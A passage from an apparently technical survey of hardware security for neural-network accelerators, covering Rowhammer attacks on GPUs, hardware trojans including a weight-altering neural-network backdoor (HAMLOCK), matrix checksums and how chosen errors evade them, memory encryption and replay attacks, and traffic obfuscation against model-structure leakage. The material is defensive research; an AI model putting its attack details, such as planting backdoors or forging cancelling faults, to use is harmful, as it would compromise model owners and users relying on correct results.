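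They also took control of the host computer with ECC on, again through the page tables. A detected error doesn't stop the GPU at once, so the corrupted table stays in use for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough for the attack. This version works only if the computer's IOMMU, which can restrict the GPU's access to main memory, is off. The version that uses an undetected error works even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable cells took about four days, and the attack took under two minutes.

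Nvidia issued a security notice in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), the company advises owners to use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for unusual numbers of memory errors and restrict untrusted programs. Lin and colleagues argue that a more complete solution needs stronger error correction or memory that better tracks how often each row is accessed.

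So far, these attacks work only on workstation GPUs of one generation. *GPUThor* produced no bit flips on the other GPUs the researchers tested, which included newer models with GDDR6 and one with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in large TPUs and Trainium chips. High-bandwidth memory can also be vulnerable, as Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests that flipped bits in an older version after about 20,000 accesses to a row. An attacker would still have to get around the chip's defences and run a program that accesses the same memory as the victim.

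### Trojans that wait for an unusual pattern

A hardware trojan can cause the same kinds of error from inside the chip. With a fixed schedule, an accelerator normally steps through its addresses in a regular order, so the trojan's designer can set it to activate only after many consecutive reads of the same address. Tests with ordinary networks never set off this trigger.

As examples of this trigger, Lee and colleagues cite designs that compute inside memory. In some of these, repeated reading changes the electrical resistance of a cell, which the trojan can detect directly. A digital accelerator would need an extra circuit to count the accesses. The attacker would also need a way to cause the unusual pattern, for example by running a specially written program on the chip.

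Regular memory traffic can also help a trojan find its target. *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* describes a trojan in the memory controller that uses the order of memory accesses to identify the input image. The trojan activates when the image contains a particular shape. An attacker can insert it without access to the model.

Other trojans depend on the weights. In HAMLOCK, covered in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, a dishonest manufacturer slightly alters the customer's weights and adds a small circuit that works with them. On a chip built for VGG-16, the simplest circuit added about 1% overhead, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation between chips.

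Because the PEs are identical, one defence is to add a spare that repeats the work of each regular PE in turn and compares the results. This finds a PE that is always faulty, but it can miss a trojan that is active only while the spare is checking a different PE.

### Checking a matrix product with sums

A chip can check a whole matrix product without computing it twice. For any matrices A and B, the column sums of A, multiplied by B, equal the column sums of AB. Each output is a sum of products, and the order in which the chip adds them makes no difference. With the same numbers as before:

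```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     AB = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |          | 43  50 |

Column sums of A:             4, 6
Multiplied by B:              4×5 + 6×7 = 62,   4×6 + 6×8 = 72
Column sums of AB:            19 + 43 = 62,     22 + 50 = 72
```

If a fault changes the 43 to 47, the left column adds up to 66 instead of 62, so the chip detects an error of 4 in that column. It can find the row in the same way, because A multiplied by the row sums of B equals the row sums of AB. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, which gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. The second row of the faulty result adds up to 97 instead of 93, so the error is in the second row of the left column, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

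The check takes little computation because it replaces a whole matrix with a single row. Multiplying two 256 by 256 matrices takes 16.8 million multiplications, and the column check adds 65,536, or 0.4%, plus some additions. In a weight-stationary array, the column sums can pass through the PEs as one more row after the ordinary inputs, but they are larger than those inputs. In AlexNet's second layer, a column sum covers 729 values and can need 18 bits, so an array with 8-bit inputs would have to split the row of sums into three rows.

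The column check misses one of the most important faults, a weight that Rowhammer changes before the chip starts. If the 5 in B has already become a 4, both sides of the comparison use the wrong weight. The left column of the result, 18 and 40, adds up to 58, and the check also gives 4 × 4 + 6 × 7 = 58. The row check catches this error if the owner calculated the row sums of B while the weights were still correct. The row totals should then be 41 and 93, but the faulty result gives 40 and 90.

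A deliberate attacker can also choose errors that cancel out. Adding 4 to the 19 and subtracting 4 from the 43 leaves the column sum at 62, although both row sums change. Four errors can defeat both checks:

```
| 19+4  22−4 |     | 23  18 |     Row sums:     41, 93
| 43−4  50+4 |  =  | 39  54 |     Column sums:  62, 72
```

Random faults would rarely match this well, and neither would those caused by the voltage drops in *DeepStrike*. An attacker who can write to memory could easily make faults match, or change the stored sums to fit. Lee and colleagues raise the same objection to simple checksums on stored weights and describe a design that encrypts the weights together with their check bits to make forgery harder.

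The chip can make cancellation difficult by multiplying each row by a secret random number before adding. The two errors of 4 in the left column then cancel only if both rows get the same number. With 256 possible numbers, there is a 1 in 256 chance of this, and the chip can reduce it further by repeating the check with new numbers. Lee and colleagues describe a more elaborate method for finding trojans, in which the chip must give a trusted verifier a proof that its matrix product is correct.

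Even then, floating-point arithmetic leaves some room for evasion, because rounding makes the two sides differ slightly in normal operation. The chip has to accept differences up to some limit, and an attacker can keep errors below it. A weight that has grown 65,536-fold would usually stand out, but many small, well-chosen errors might not.

The check also covers only the multiplication. It doesn't detect inputs that were already wrong or faults in the later step that replaces negative numbers with zero. On a fixed schedule, the comparison happens at a predictable time, so an attacker could also target it with a fault. If software does the comparison, an attacker with the access that *GPUBreach* provides could remove it from the program.

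## Defences that use the fixed schedule and defences that hide it

Matrix checksums can catch errors in the arithmetic, but an attacker at the memory bus can read or replace the weights and feature maps before the arithmetic starts. To prevent this, a chip can encrypt everything it sends to off-chip memory and check everything it reads back. On a CPU, this takes a lot of memory and time. An accelerator needs much less of both because it moves data on a fixed schedule. However, the schedule stays visible in the encrypted traffic, so an owner who wants to keep the model structure secret needs further defences that make the traffic less regular.

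### Encryption, tags and replay attacks

Most memory encryption works in counter mode. For each 16 bytes of data, the chip runs the AES cipher on the memory address and a version number, using a secret key, to produce a random-looking string of bits called a pad. The chip XORs the pad with the data and writes the result to memory. If four bits of data are 0110 and the pad is 1010, the chip writes 1100. To read the data back, it computes the same pad and XORs it with the stored bits, which turns 1100 back into 0110. It can compute the pad while the data are on their way from memory, so decryption adds little delay.

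The chip must never use a pad twice. If it encrypted 0110 and later 0011 with the pad 1010, the attacker would see 1100 and 1001. XORing these gives 0101, which is also the XOR of the two original values, so the attacker would learn which of their bits differ. The version number prevents this because the chip increases it with every write to the same address.

Encryption doesn't stop tampering, because an attacker who flips a bit of the encrypted data flips the same bit of the decrypted data, which could be the highest bit of a weight. The chip therefore computes a tag, called a message authentication code (MAC, unrelated to multiply-accumulate), from the encrypted data, the address, the version number and a secret key, and stores it with the data. Without the key, an attacker can't make a valid tag for altered data.

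The attacker can still reuse an old tag in a replay attack. Suppose she records an encrypted feature map and its tag while the accelerator analyses one patient's scan, then writes both back to the same address during the next patient's scan. If the version number is also in memory, she can restore the old one too. All three then match, so the check passes and the second patient gets a result based partly on the first patient's scan.

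### The cost on a CPU

A program on a CPU can write to any address any number of times, so the CPU has to store a version number for every block of memory. With 16 GiB of memory in 64-byte blocks, there are 2³⁴ / 2⁶ = 2²⁸ version numbers, or about 268 million. At eight bytes each, they take up 2 GiB, and an eight-byte tag for each block takes up another 2 GiB.

The CPU also has to protect the version numbers from replay, usually with a Merkle tree. It computes a short code for each group of eight version numbers, then a code for each group of eight codes, and so on until one code is left, which it keeps on the chip. If an attacker restores an old version number, it no longer matches the code above it, and the attacker can't replace the last code. In this example, the tree has ten levels and takes up about 0.3 GiB. A read can require several more reads to check the levels above it, unless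 they are already cached.

According to *MGX*, the 56-bit version numbers in Intel's SGX add 11% to storage and memory traffic. General-purpose protection of this kind slowed an accelerator by 20% to 30% in the paper's simulations.

### Computing the version numbers instead

An accelerator usually writes each value of a feature map once per layer, in an order set in advance. It can therefore work out the version number of any block from its position in the schedule. *MGX* does this with two counters on the chip:

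```
weights:       version = models loaded so far
feature maps:  version = requests so far × 256 + layer number
```

Suppose the accelerator is working on request 1,000 and reads the feature map with layer number 3. The version number is 1,000 × 256 + 3 = 256,003. If the attacker puts back the same feature map from request 999, its tag will contain the version number 255,747, and the check will fail. The chip needs no tree because the attacker can't reach the counters.

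A layer that writes partial sums to memory needs a separate version number for each pass. In the 4 by 4 example from the first section, a chip with no room for partial sums would write Y11 after step 1 and again after step 2, with a different version number each time.

The scheme requires that the chip never reuse a version number for writes to the same address, and that each read use the number from the latest write to that address. Different addresses can share a number because the address also goes into the pad. With 64-bit version numbers, the formula above allows 2⁵⁶ requests before the chip needs a new key, which would take more than 2,000 years at a million requests per second.

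The scheme also works for training, where one counter is enough for all the weights because the chip updates them equally often. Dynamic pruning doesn't break it either. When *MGX* stored ResNet-50's feature maps in a compressed format, the number of accesses varied from 1.94 million to 2.24 million per image, but the version numbers still depended only on the request and the layer. The chip can safely skip a write as long as it never reads that location later.

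*MGX* still stores tags in memory, but each tag covers a large block rather than a 64-byte line. In simulation, it slowed both inference and training by less than 1%. If version numbers never repeat, an attacker can read or forge the data only by breaking AES in counter mode or the function that computes the tags. This protection covers the contents of memory but not the pattern of accesses.

### GuardNN

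Computing version numbers on the chip also reduces how much of the system a user has to trust. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *GuardNN*, designed an accelerator that protects data even if an attacker controls the host computer:

1. The user checks a certificate for the accelerator's built-in key and agrees on a session key with the accelerator.
2. The user sends the weights and inputs in encrypted form. The accelerator decrypts them on the chip and encrypts them again for its own memory.
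3. The host computer chooses which operations to run. None of the available instructions outputs unencrypted data.
4. The accelerator encrypts the result so that only the user can read it.

The host supplies the version number for reading a feature map. If the number is wrong, the accelerator decrypts the data into nonsense, but this reveals nothing because the result leaves the chip encrypted.

GuardNN can keep data private without checking integrity tags because it has no instruction for outputting secrets and, for a dense network, its timing and memory addresses don't depend on the data. On a CPU, privacy depends on detecting alterations, since an attacker who alters a protected program might make it output its secrets. A GuardNN user who also wants to check that results are correct can turn the tags on, and the accelerator then signs a record of the weights, inputs and instructions it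 used.

Hua and colleagues built the version without tags on an FPGA. It slowed four image-recognition networks by between 0.2% and 3.1%, mostly because its three AES engines couldn't always keep up. They calculated that a fourth engine would reduce the maximum slowdown to 1.9%.

Hua and colleagues used only simulation to test the version of GuardNN with tags, on a model of Google's first TPU. Conventional protection increased memory traffic by 35.3% and slowed inference by a factor of 1.25. GuardNN increased traffic by 2.4%. Its effect on speed is less certain because they report an average slowdown of 1.05% in one place and 5% for VGG-16 in another. The first figure may be a misprint for a factor of 1.05.

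GuardNN treats the model structure as public, even though its designers include all three researchers who showed in 2018 how to recover the structure from encrypted traffic. It also does not cover power and electromagnetic attacks, which call for defences such as masking.

### When tiles and tags don't line up

To check a tag, the chip has to read the whole block the tag covers. This wastes no traffic if each block is exactly one tile, but two consecutive layers often divide the same feature map into different tiles. One of the second layer's tiles may then overlap several of the first layer's, and the chip has to read all of those in full.

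*S2Loop* (Strzeszynski, Tong and colleagues) uses the example of a 12 by 12 feature map that one layer writes in 4 by 4 tiles and the next layer reads in 6 by 6 tiles. The table compares four ways to assign the tags, assuming one byte per value and 16 bytes per tag. The last column shows the same example with every tile and block 16 times as wide and 16 times as high.

| Each tag covers | Extra values read | Tags read | Extra bytes | Extra bytes with larger tiles |
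|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole 4 by 4 tile | 112 | 16 | 368 | 28,928 |
| Half a tile, 2 by 4 | 48 | 24 | 432 | 12,672 |
| A 2 by 2 block | 0 | 36 | 576 | 576 |
| A piece cut along the edges of both sets of tiles | 0 | 16 | 256 | 256 |

The 2 by 2 blocks fit evenly into both sets of tiles, so the chip reads no unneeded values. With very small tiles, the additional tags add more data than this avoids. With larger tiles, the tags add little, and avoiding unneeded values matters more. Strzeszynski and colleagues count a tag as no larger than one value, which makes the 2 by 2 blocks look better than the 2 by 4 blocks even with small tiles.

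The chip can also read the whole feature map between the two layers, compute new tags for the new tiles, and write it back, but this takes extra time and traffic. Convolution also causes overlaps within a single layer. A filter at the edge of a tile needs some values from the next tile, so the chip reads and checks those values more than once.

### Choosing tiles and tags together

In *SecureLoop* (2023), Lee, Yan and colleagues treat choosing the tiles and the tags as one scheduling problem. Their tool first searches for good schedules for each layer, given how fast the chip can encrypt and decrypt. It then calculates the best block size for the tags. Finally, it adjusts the schedules of neighbouring layers together, because a tile size that suits one layer can cause extra reads in the next.

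*SecureLoop* found schedules that ran up to 33.2% faster than those from a scheduler that ignores encryption, on the same protected accelerator. This recovers some of the speed lost to protection but doesn't make the accelerator faster than an unprotected one.

Lee and colleagues also show that three fast encryption engines would need about 35% as much logic as the whole of Eyeriss, a small, low-power accelerator. By contrast, Hua and colleagues estimated that enough engines for the first TPU would add 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power use. Memory encryption therefore has a larger relative overhead on the small devices whose memory buses are easiest to probe.

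*S2Loop* is a successor to *SecureLoop* that allows blocks such as the 2 by 2 ones in the table. *SecureLoop* considers only blocks made by laying a tile's values out in a single line and cutting it into equal lengths. It also assumes that on-chip memory always delivers data at full speed. With a more realistic memory model, *S2Loop* found a schedule for ResNet-18 that was 1.32 times as fast as *SecureLoop*'s. The running times that Strzeszynski and colleagues predicted were within 7.3% of those from a detailed hardware design.

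### One tag per layer

Once the chip computes its own version numbers, the tags account for most of the remaining memory traffic. In February 2026, Xuan, Xuan and colleagues proposed in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* to combine all of a layer's tags into one, which is small enough to keep on the chip. The chip XORs the blocks' tags together as it writes the blocks, does the same when the next layer reads them, and compares the two results at the end.

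XOR gives the same result in any order, so Xuan and colleagues include each block's address and position in its tag. Otherwise, the scheme would not detect an attacker swapping two tiles.

They simulated 13 networks on two accelerators, one modelled on the first TPU and one on a Samsung phone chip:

| Protection | Data covered by each tag | Slowdown, server chip | Slowdown, phone chip |
|---|---|---|---|
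| Like SGX, with stored version numbers and a tree | 64 bytes | 22.04% | 21.10% |
| Like SGX | 512 bytes | 8.49% | 5.84% |
| Like *MGX*, with computed version numbers | 64 bytes | 10.93% | 10.95% |
| Like *MGX* | 512 bytes | 4.28% | 2.90% |
| Xuan and colleagues | A whole layer | Negligible | Negligible |

Block size matters about as much as the method. Even the scheme modelled on SGX was faster with 512-byte blocks than the *MGX* scheme was with 64-byte blocks. Block size also helps explain why the slowdowns for *MGX* are larger here than the under 1% its designers reported, since they matched the blocks to the accelerator's transfers.

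The way the design generates its pads is riskier. AES produces only 16 bytes of pad at a time, so a fast chip normally needs several engines. Xuan and colleagues use one engine and XOR its pad with different combinations of AES's internal keys to get more pads. This is not a standard method, and its security rests on their own argument. Suppose two pieces of a block use the pads S XOR a and S XOR b. XORing the two encrypted pieces cancels S and leaves the two original pieces XORed with each other and with a XOR b. Because a XOR b doesn't depend on the address or the version number, an attacker who knows that one block contains only zeros can calculate it, then use it to find the XOR of the original pieces in any other block with the same combinations. The layer tags don't need this shortcut, so a designer could use them with ordinary pads.

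Many of the same researchers published a scheduler called Seculor in November 2026, in *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators*. Seculor divides each feature map along the edges of both layers' tiles, as in the last row of the tile table. It can calculate these pieces before the run because the tiles don't depend on the input. The chip checks each piece once and again combines the tags into one per layer.

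In simulations of three image-recognition networks, Seculor ran an average of 50.2% faster than a scheduler like *SecureLoop* (21.3% for AlexNet, 48.6% for ResNet-18 and 80.8% for MobileNetV2). Another test in the same paper, with a 64 kB on-chip buffer, found gains of only 2.2% to 8.9% over the same kind of scheduler. The main tests used a 32 kB buffer, but buffer size doesn't explain the difference, because the paper describes Seculor's advantage as largest at 64 kB. The 50.2% average is therefore weak evidence of how much faster the method would be on a real chip.

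### Hiding the addresses completely

None of these schemes hides the addresses, sizes or timing of data transfers, which are enough to recover a model's structure. The most thorough way to hide the addresses is oblivious RAM, which moves data to a new random location every time the chip uses it.

A common version, Path ORAM, arranges memory as a binary tree in which each node has room for a few blocks. The chip assigns each block to a random leaf and keeps the block somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. To read a block, it does the following:

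1. It looks up the block's leaf in a private table.
2. It reads every block on the path from the root to that leaf, including the empty ones.
3. It assigns the block it wanted to a new random leaf.
4. It encrypts everything again and writes the path back, moving each block as far down as its leaf allows.

The attacker sees the chip read and rewrite a random path on each request, but can't tell which block the chip requested or whether it has requested that block before. Any two sequences of requests with the same length provably look the same to an attacker who sees only the addresses.

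This defence greatly increases memory traffic. Suppose a network uses 1 GiB of memory in 65,536 tiles of 16 KiB each. A tree with 15 levels and four tiles per node has room for about twice as many. Each path contains 15 × 4 = 60 tiles, and the chip reads the whole path and writes it back, so it transfers 120 tiles to use one. An accelerator that already spends much of its time waiting for memory could become about a hundred times slower.

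Even then, the attacker could count the transfers and time them. A larger network needs more transfers, and pauses between layers could still be visible. Hiding the number and timing of transfers takes a traffic shaper, which sends data at a fixed rate and fills any gaps with dummy transfers. *Obsidian* (2024), a design tool for secure accelerators, includes in its estimates the delays from traffic shaping, encryption and erasing secret data on the chip.

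### Dummy traffic and disguised layers

Lower-overhead defences make the traffic misleading without hiding it completely. The accelerator can add dummy reads and writes, shuffle the order of the tiles, or keep part of a feature map on the chip. Developers can also change the network's structure without changing its output. For example, adding a ring of zeros around a 3 by 3 filter makes it a 5 by 5 filter, which gives the same output if the input has one more pixel of padding on each side. The attacker then sees 25 weights instead of nine, but the accelerator does almost three times as much work. Developers can also widen a layer with filters that have no effect, split one layer into two, or merge two layers.

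Shrivastava and Sarangi argue in *NeuroPlug* that an attacker can undo most of these changes:

- In one defence, the first layer of a small VGG-16 wrote 1,568 real blocks and 784 dummy blocks. The next layer never read the dummy blocks, so the attacker could ignore them.
- Another defence added random amounts of traffic that averaged 22,400. An attacker who averages many runs gets the true amount plus 22,400, and can subtract this number if an employee of the manufacturer reveals it.
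- A third defence, DNNCloak, made the next part of a layer read the dummy data and write them back. The values at those addresses never changed, which gave them away.

The third weakness exists only if writing the same value twice produces the same encrypted data. Using a new version number for each write, as in *MGX*, would remove this weakness because the encrypted data would change every time.

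Shrivastava and Sarangi report breaking six earlier defences with at most 60,000 runs of the victim network. They estimate that this would take eight to ten hours on a real chip. They also argue that a defence should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about the hardware except the key.

### Packing tiles into equal bins

In *SparseLock*, Shrivastava and Sarangi use compression to disguise the size of a layer. The accelerator compresses and encrypts each tile, then packs the tiles into 60 kB bins. It always reads or writes a whole bin and fills any empty space with padding. An on-chip table, usually 3.5 to 5 kB, records where each tile is.

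Suppose each bin holds 60 kB and a layer's three tiles compress to 25, 30 and 20 kB. The first two fit in one bin, with 5 kB of padding, and the third goes in another. A different layer whose two tiles compress to 40 and 50 kB also uses two bins. The attacker sees two 60 kB transfers in both cases and can't tell how many tiles there were or their size before compression. The accelerator also keeps some of each layer's output on the chip, which makes it harder to see where one layer ends and the next begins.

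In simulations with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the scheme made an accelerator about 1.7 times as fast as the unprotected version, because compression reduced the traffic. Compression alone made it 2.5 times as fast, so hiding the structure reduces the speed by about a third compared with using only compression.

HuffDuff, the attack that finds filter sizes from compressed traffic, normally leaves 40 to 70 possible structures for these networks. Shrivastava and Sarangi could not get it to work against *SparseLock*, and estimated that more than 10⁹⁶ structures remained possible. They also argue that the contents of the bins are hard to work out because the underlying problem, inverse bin packing, is NP-hard. This means that no known fast method solves every case, but a typical neural network might still be easy to reconstruct, and they don't prove that an attacker would have to solve the problem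 at all.

### Multiplying the noise

*NeuroPlug* develops the same idea further. Earlier defences add an amount N to the true traffic X, and an attacker can estimate N from many runs. *NeuroPlug* also multiplies the traffic by a compression ratio C:

```
observed traffic = C × X + N
```

In the networks that Shrivastava and Sarangi studied, compression shrank the data by a factor of 1.5 to 40. Leaving N aside, an attacker who sees 1 MB of traffic can tell only that the original data was between 1.5 and 40 MB. Averaging many runs doesn't reveal the compression factor C because it depends on the network's own values.

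The accelerator stores a layer's tiles end to end and divides the sequence into equal bins, so a tile can start in one bin and end in the next. It leaves a random amount of empty space in each bin and takes the same time to process every bin. The settings for this random space are part of the encrypted model, so they can differ between models, and an insider at the chip manufacturer can't reveal them.

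The first layer needs extra protection because the attacker may have chosen the input and could estimate how well it compresses. *NeuroPlug* therefore adds dummy data to that layer before compressing it.

Reading the same weights repeatedly would also reveal information about the size of the input. To avoid this when neither the weights nor the feature map fits on the chip, *NeuroPlug* stores several copies of the weights in a row, and the accelerator reads the next copy instead of returning to the first. The extra copies take up more memory.

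Shrivastava and Sarangi estimate that an attacker would have to consider about 10⁷⁰ structures for VGG-16, compared with 10²⁶ if the defence used only the added noise. In their simulations, *NeuroPlug* was 15% faster than DNNCloak. They call the 1.58 mm² of additional circuits modest, but the accelerator itself was only 5.5 mm². Connections that skip layers also remain visible, since the accelerator has to read an earlier feature map again.

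### How much the tests show

The evidence for *SparseLock* and *NeuroPlug* consists of failed attacks, statistical tests and estimates of the number of possible structures. In one of the tests, Shrivastava and Sarangi measured how strongly the observed traffic correlated with the secret structure. They report the same values for the two older defences in both papers, so the results are probably comparable:

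| Defence | Correlation for total traffic | Correlation for the distance between writing and reading |
|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator (disguised layers) | 0.959 | 0.807 |
| DNNCloak | 0.923 | 0.781 |
| *SparseLock* | 0.566 | 0.400 |
| *NeuroPlug* | 0.243 | 0.289 |
| Random data | 0.211 | 0.298 |

By this measure, *NeuroPlug* leaks hardly more than random data, while *SparseLock* still leaks a substantial amount about dense networks, as expected, because a larger layer generally fills more bins. A low correlation doesn't rule out a more complicated relationship, so Shrivastava and Sarangi also ran other tests, though these can find only the kinds of pattern they measure.

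The estimated number of structures also depends on what the attacker knows. For VGG-16, the estimate of 10⁷⁰ structures is equivalent to multiplying together an average of about 24,000 choices for each of 16 layers. If the layers are related, as in SqueezeNet's repeated modules, the attacker doesn't have to guess each one separately. Shrivastava and Sarangi left out language models for lack of space and argued that they are hard to attack anyway because there are so many possibilities. But a language model repeats one block many times, so an attacker might need to recover only that block.

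### Keeping a hidden schedule predictable

These two groups of defences seem to have opposite requirements. Computed version numbers and well-placed tags rely on a known schedule, while hiding the structure requires traffic that is hard to predict.

For version numbers, the conflict is mostly avoidable. *SparseLock* increases a tile's version number when it compresses the tile rather than when the tile leaves the chip. Compression still follows the layer's original order, so the chip can still compute the numbers, whatever the attacker sees on the bus. More generally, the chip can use a secret key to generate a random-looking order that it can recompute later but the attacker can't. Path ORAM loses more of the benefit because how often the chip rewrites a node depends on the random paths it has chosen, so the chip can no longer work out the version number from the request and the layer.

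Tag placement is harder to combine with hiding the schedule. Seculor calculates the edges of its pieces before the run, but the compressed size of a tile depends on the input, and its place in a bin depends on the tiles before it. The chip also has to read a whole bin even if it needs only one tile, which brings back the extra reads that these schedulers remove. To hide timing, *NeuroPlug* makes every bin take as long as the slowest possible one. Hiding the schedule therefore loses some of the speed gained from careful scheduling.

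### Changing workloads and faster memory

Language models make the schedule less predictable because prompts and answers vary in length. Seculor acknowledges that its method would need to recalculate the pieces during the run if the tile sizes changed. A service could instead prepare schedules for a few fixed lengths and pad each request to the next one up. This would also hide the exact length, but a 1,100-token prompt padded to 2,048 tokens would be 46% padding.

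Mixture-of-experts models affect the two kinds of defence differently. The weights don't change during inference, so all the experts can share one version number, and the chip can read them in any order without weakening the encryption. But the addresses show which experts the model chose, and that can reveal much of the text. The simplest way to hide the choice is to read every expert for every token. For DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which uses six of the 64 experts in a layer, this would mean reading almost 11 times as many expert weights.

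Faster memory requires more encryption throughput. In Seculor's simulations, doubling the memory bandwidth gave almost no improvement because the engines couldn't encrypt and decrypt data fast enough. Xuan and colleagues list a fast AES engine that handles 16 bytes per cycle and uses 165 picojoules to do so. At a billion cycles per second, a chip that reads 8 terabytes per second would need 500 of these engines, which would use about 80 watts. Newer manufacturing would reduce this power, but computing the tags would add to it. Dummy transfers and padding go through the same engines, so hiding the structure requires even more throughput.
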